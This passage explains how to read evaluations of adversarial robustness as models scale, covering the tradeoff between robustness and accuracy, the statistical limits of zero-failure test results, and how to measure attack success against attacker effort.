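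There are also reasons to expect scale to help more with adversarial robustness. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem leaves open the possibility that today's networks are too small for the amount of data they learn from. FAR.AI acknowledges that pretraining makes image classifiers more robust to attack, and that many present weaknesses may come from incompetence and so disappear as systems improve. But it also points out that defences reduce ordinary accuracy. A leading defence from 2022 classified 84% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, which undefended models had achieved four years earlier. As long as robustness lowers accuracy, developers who compete on average scores have a reason not to pursue it, even if larger models could be made robust.

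### Reading a rising average and a flat adversarial score

A rising average score is good evidence that a model will fail less often on inputs like those in the test. It also supports some conclusions about the worst result in a small set, such as 20 similar frames or a handful of repeated answers. The number of tests limits these conclusions. If a model makes no mistakes in $n$ independent tests, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. A perfect record on 1,000 questions is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Groups that make up a small part of the test need their own scores, because a decline in one of them would barely change the average.

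The average is much weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could do. To measure that, an evaluator has to run attacks that adapt to the model and its defences, and report how success grows with the attacker's effort. Plotting success from one try to thousands of random tries, and then to a directed search, would show the level of effort at which scale stops helping.

If adversarial scores stay near zero as models grow, the models are unsafe against that attacker at that budget, however well they do elsewhere. Because of the floor effect, these scores don't establish that scale has made no difference. To find out, evaluators should measure the smallest input change that fools each model, comparing models from one family with the same training data and keeping adversarially trained models separate. If that change doesn't grow with model size, this would be much stronger evidence of a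 flat trend than near-zero scores at 4/255.
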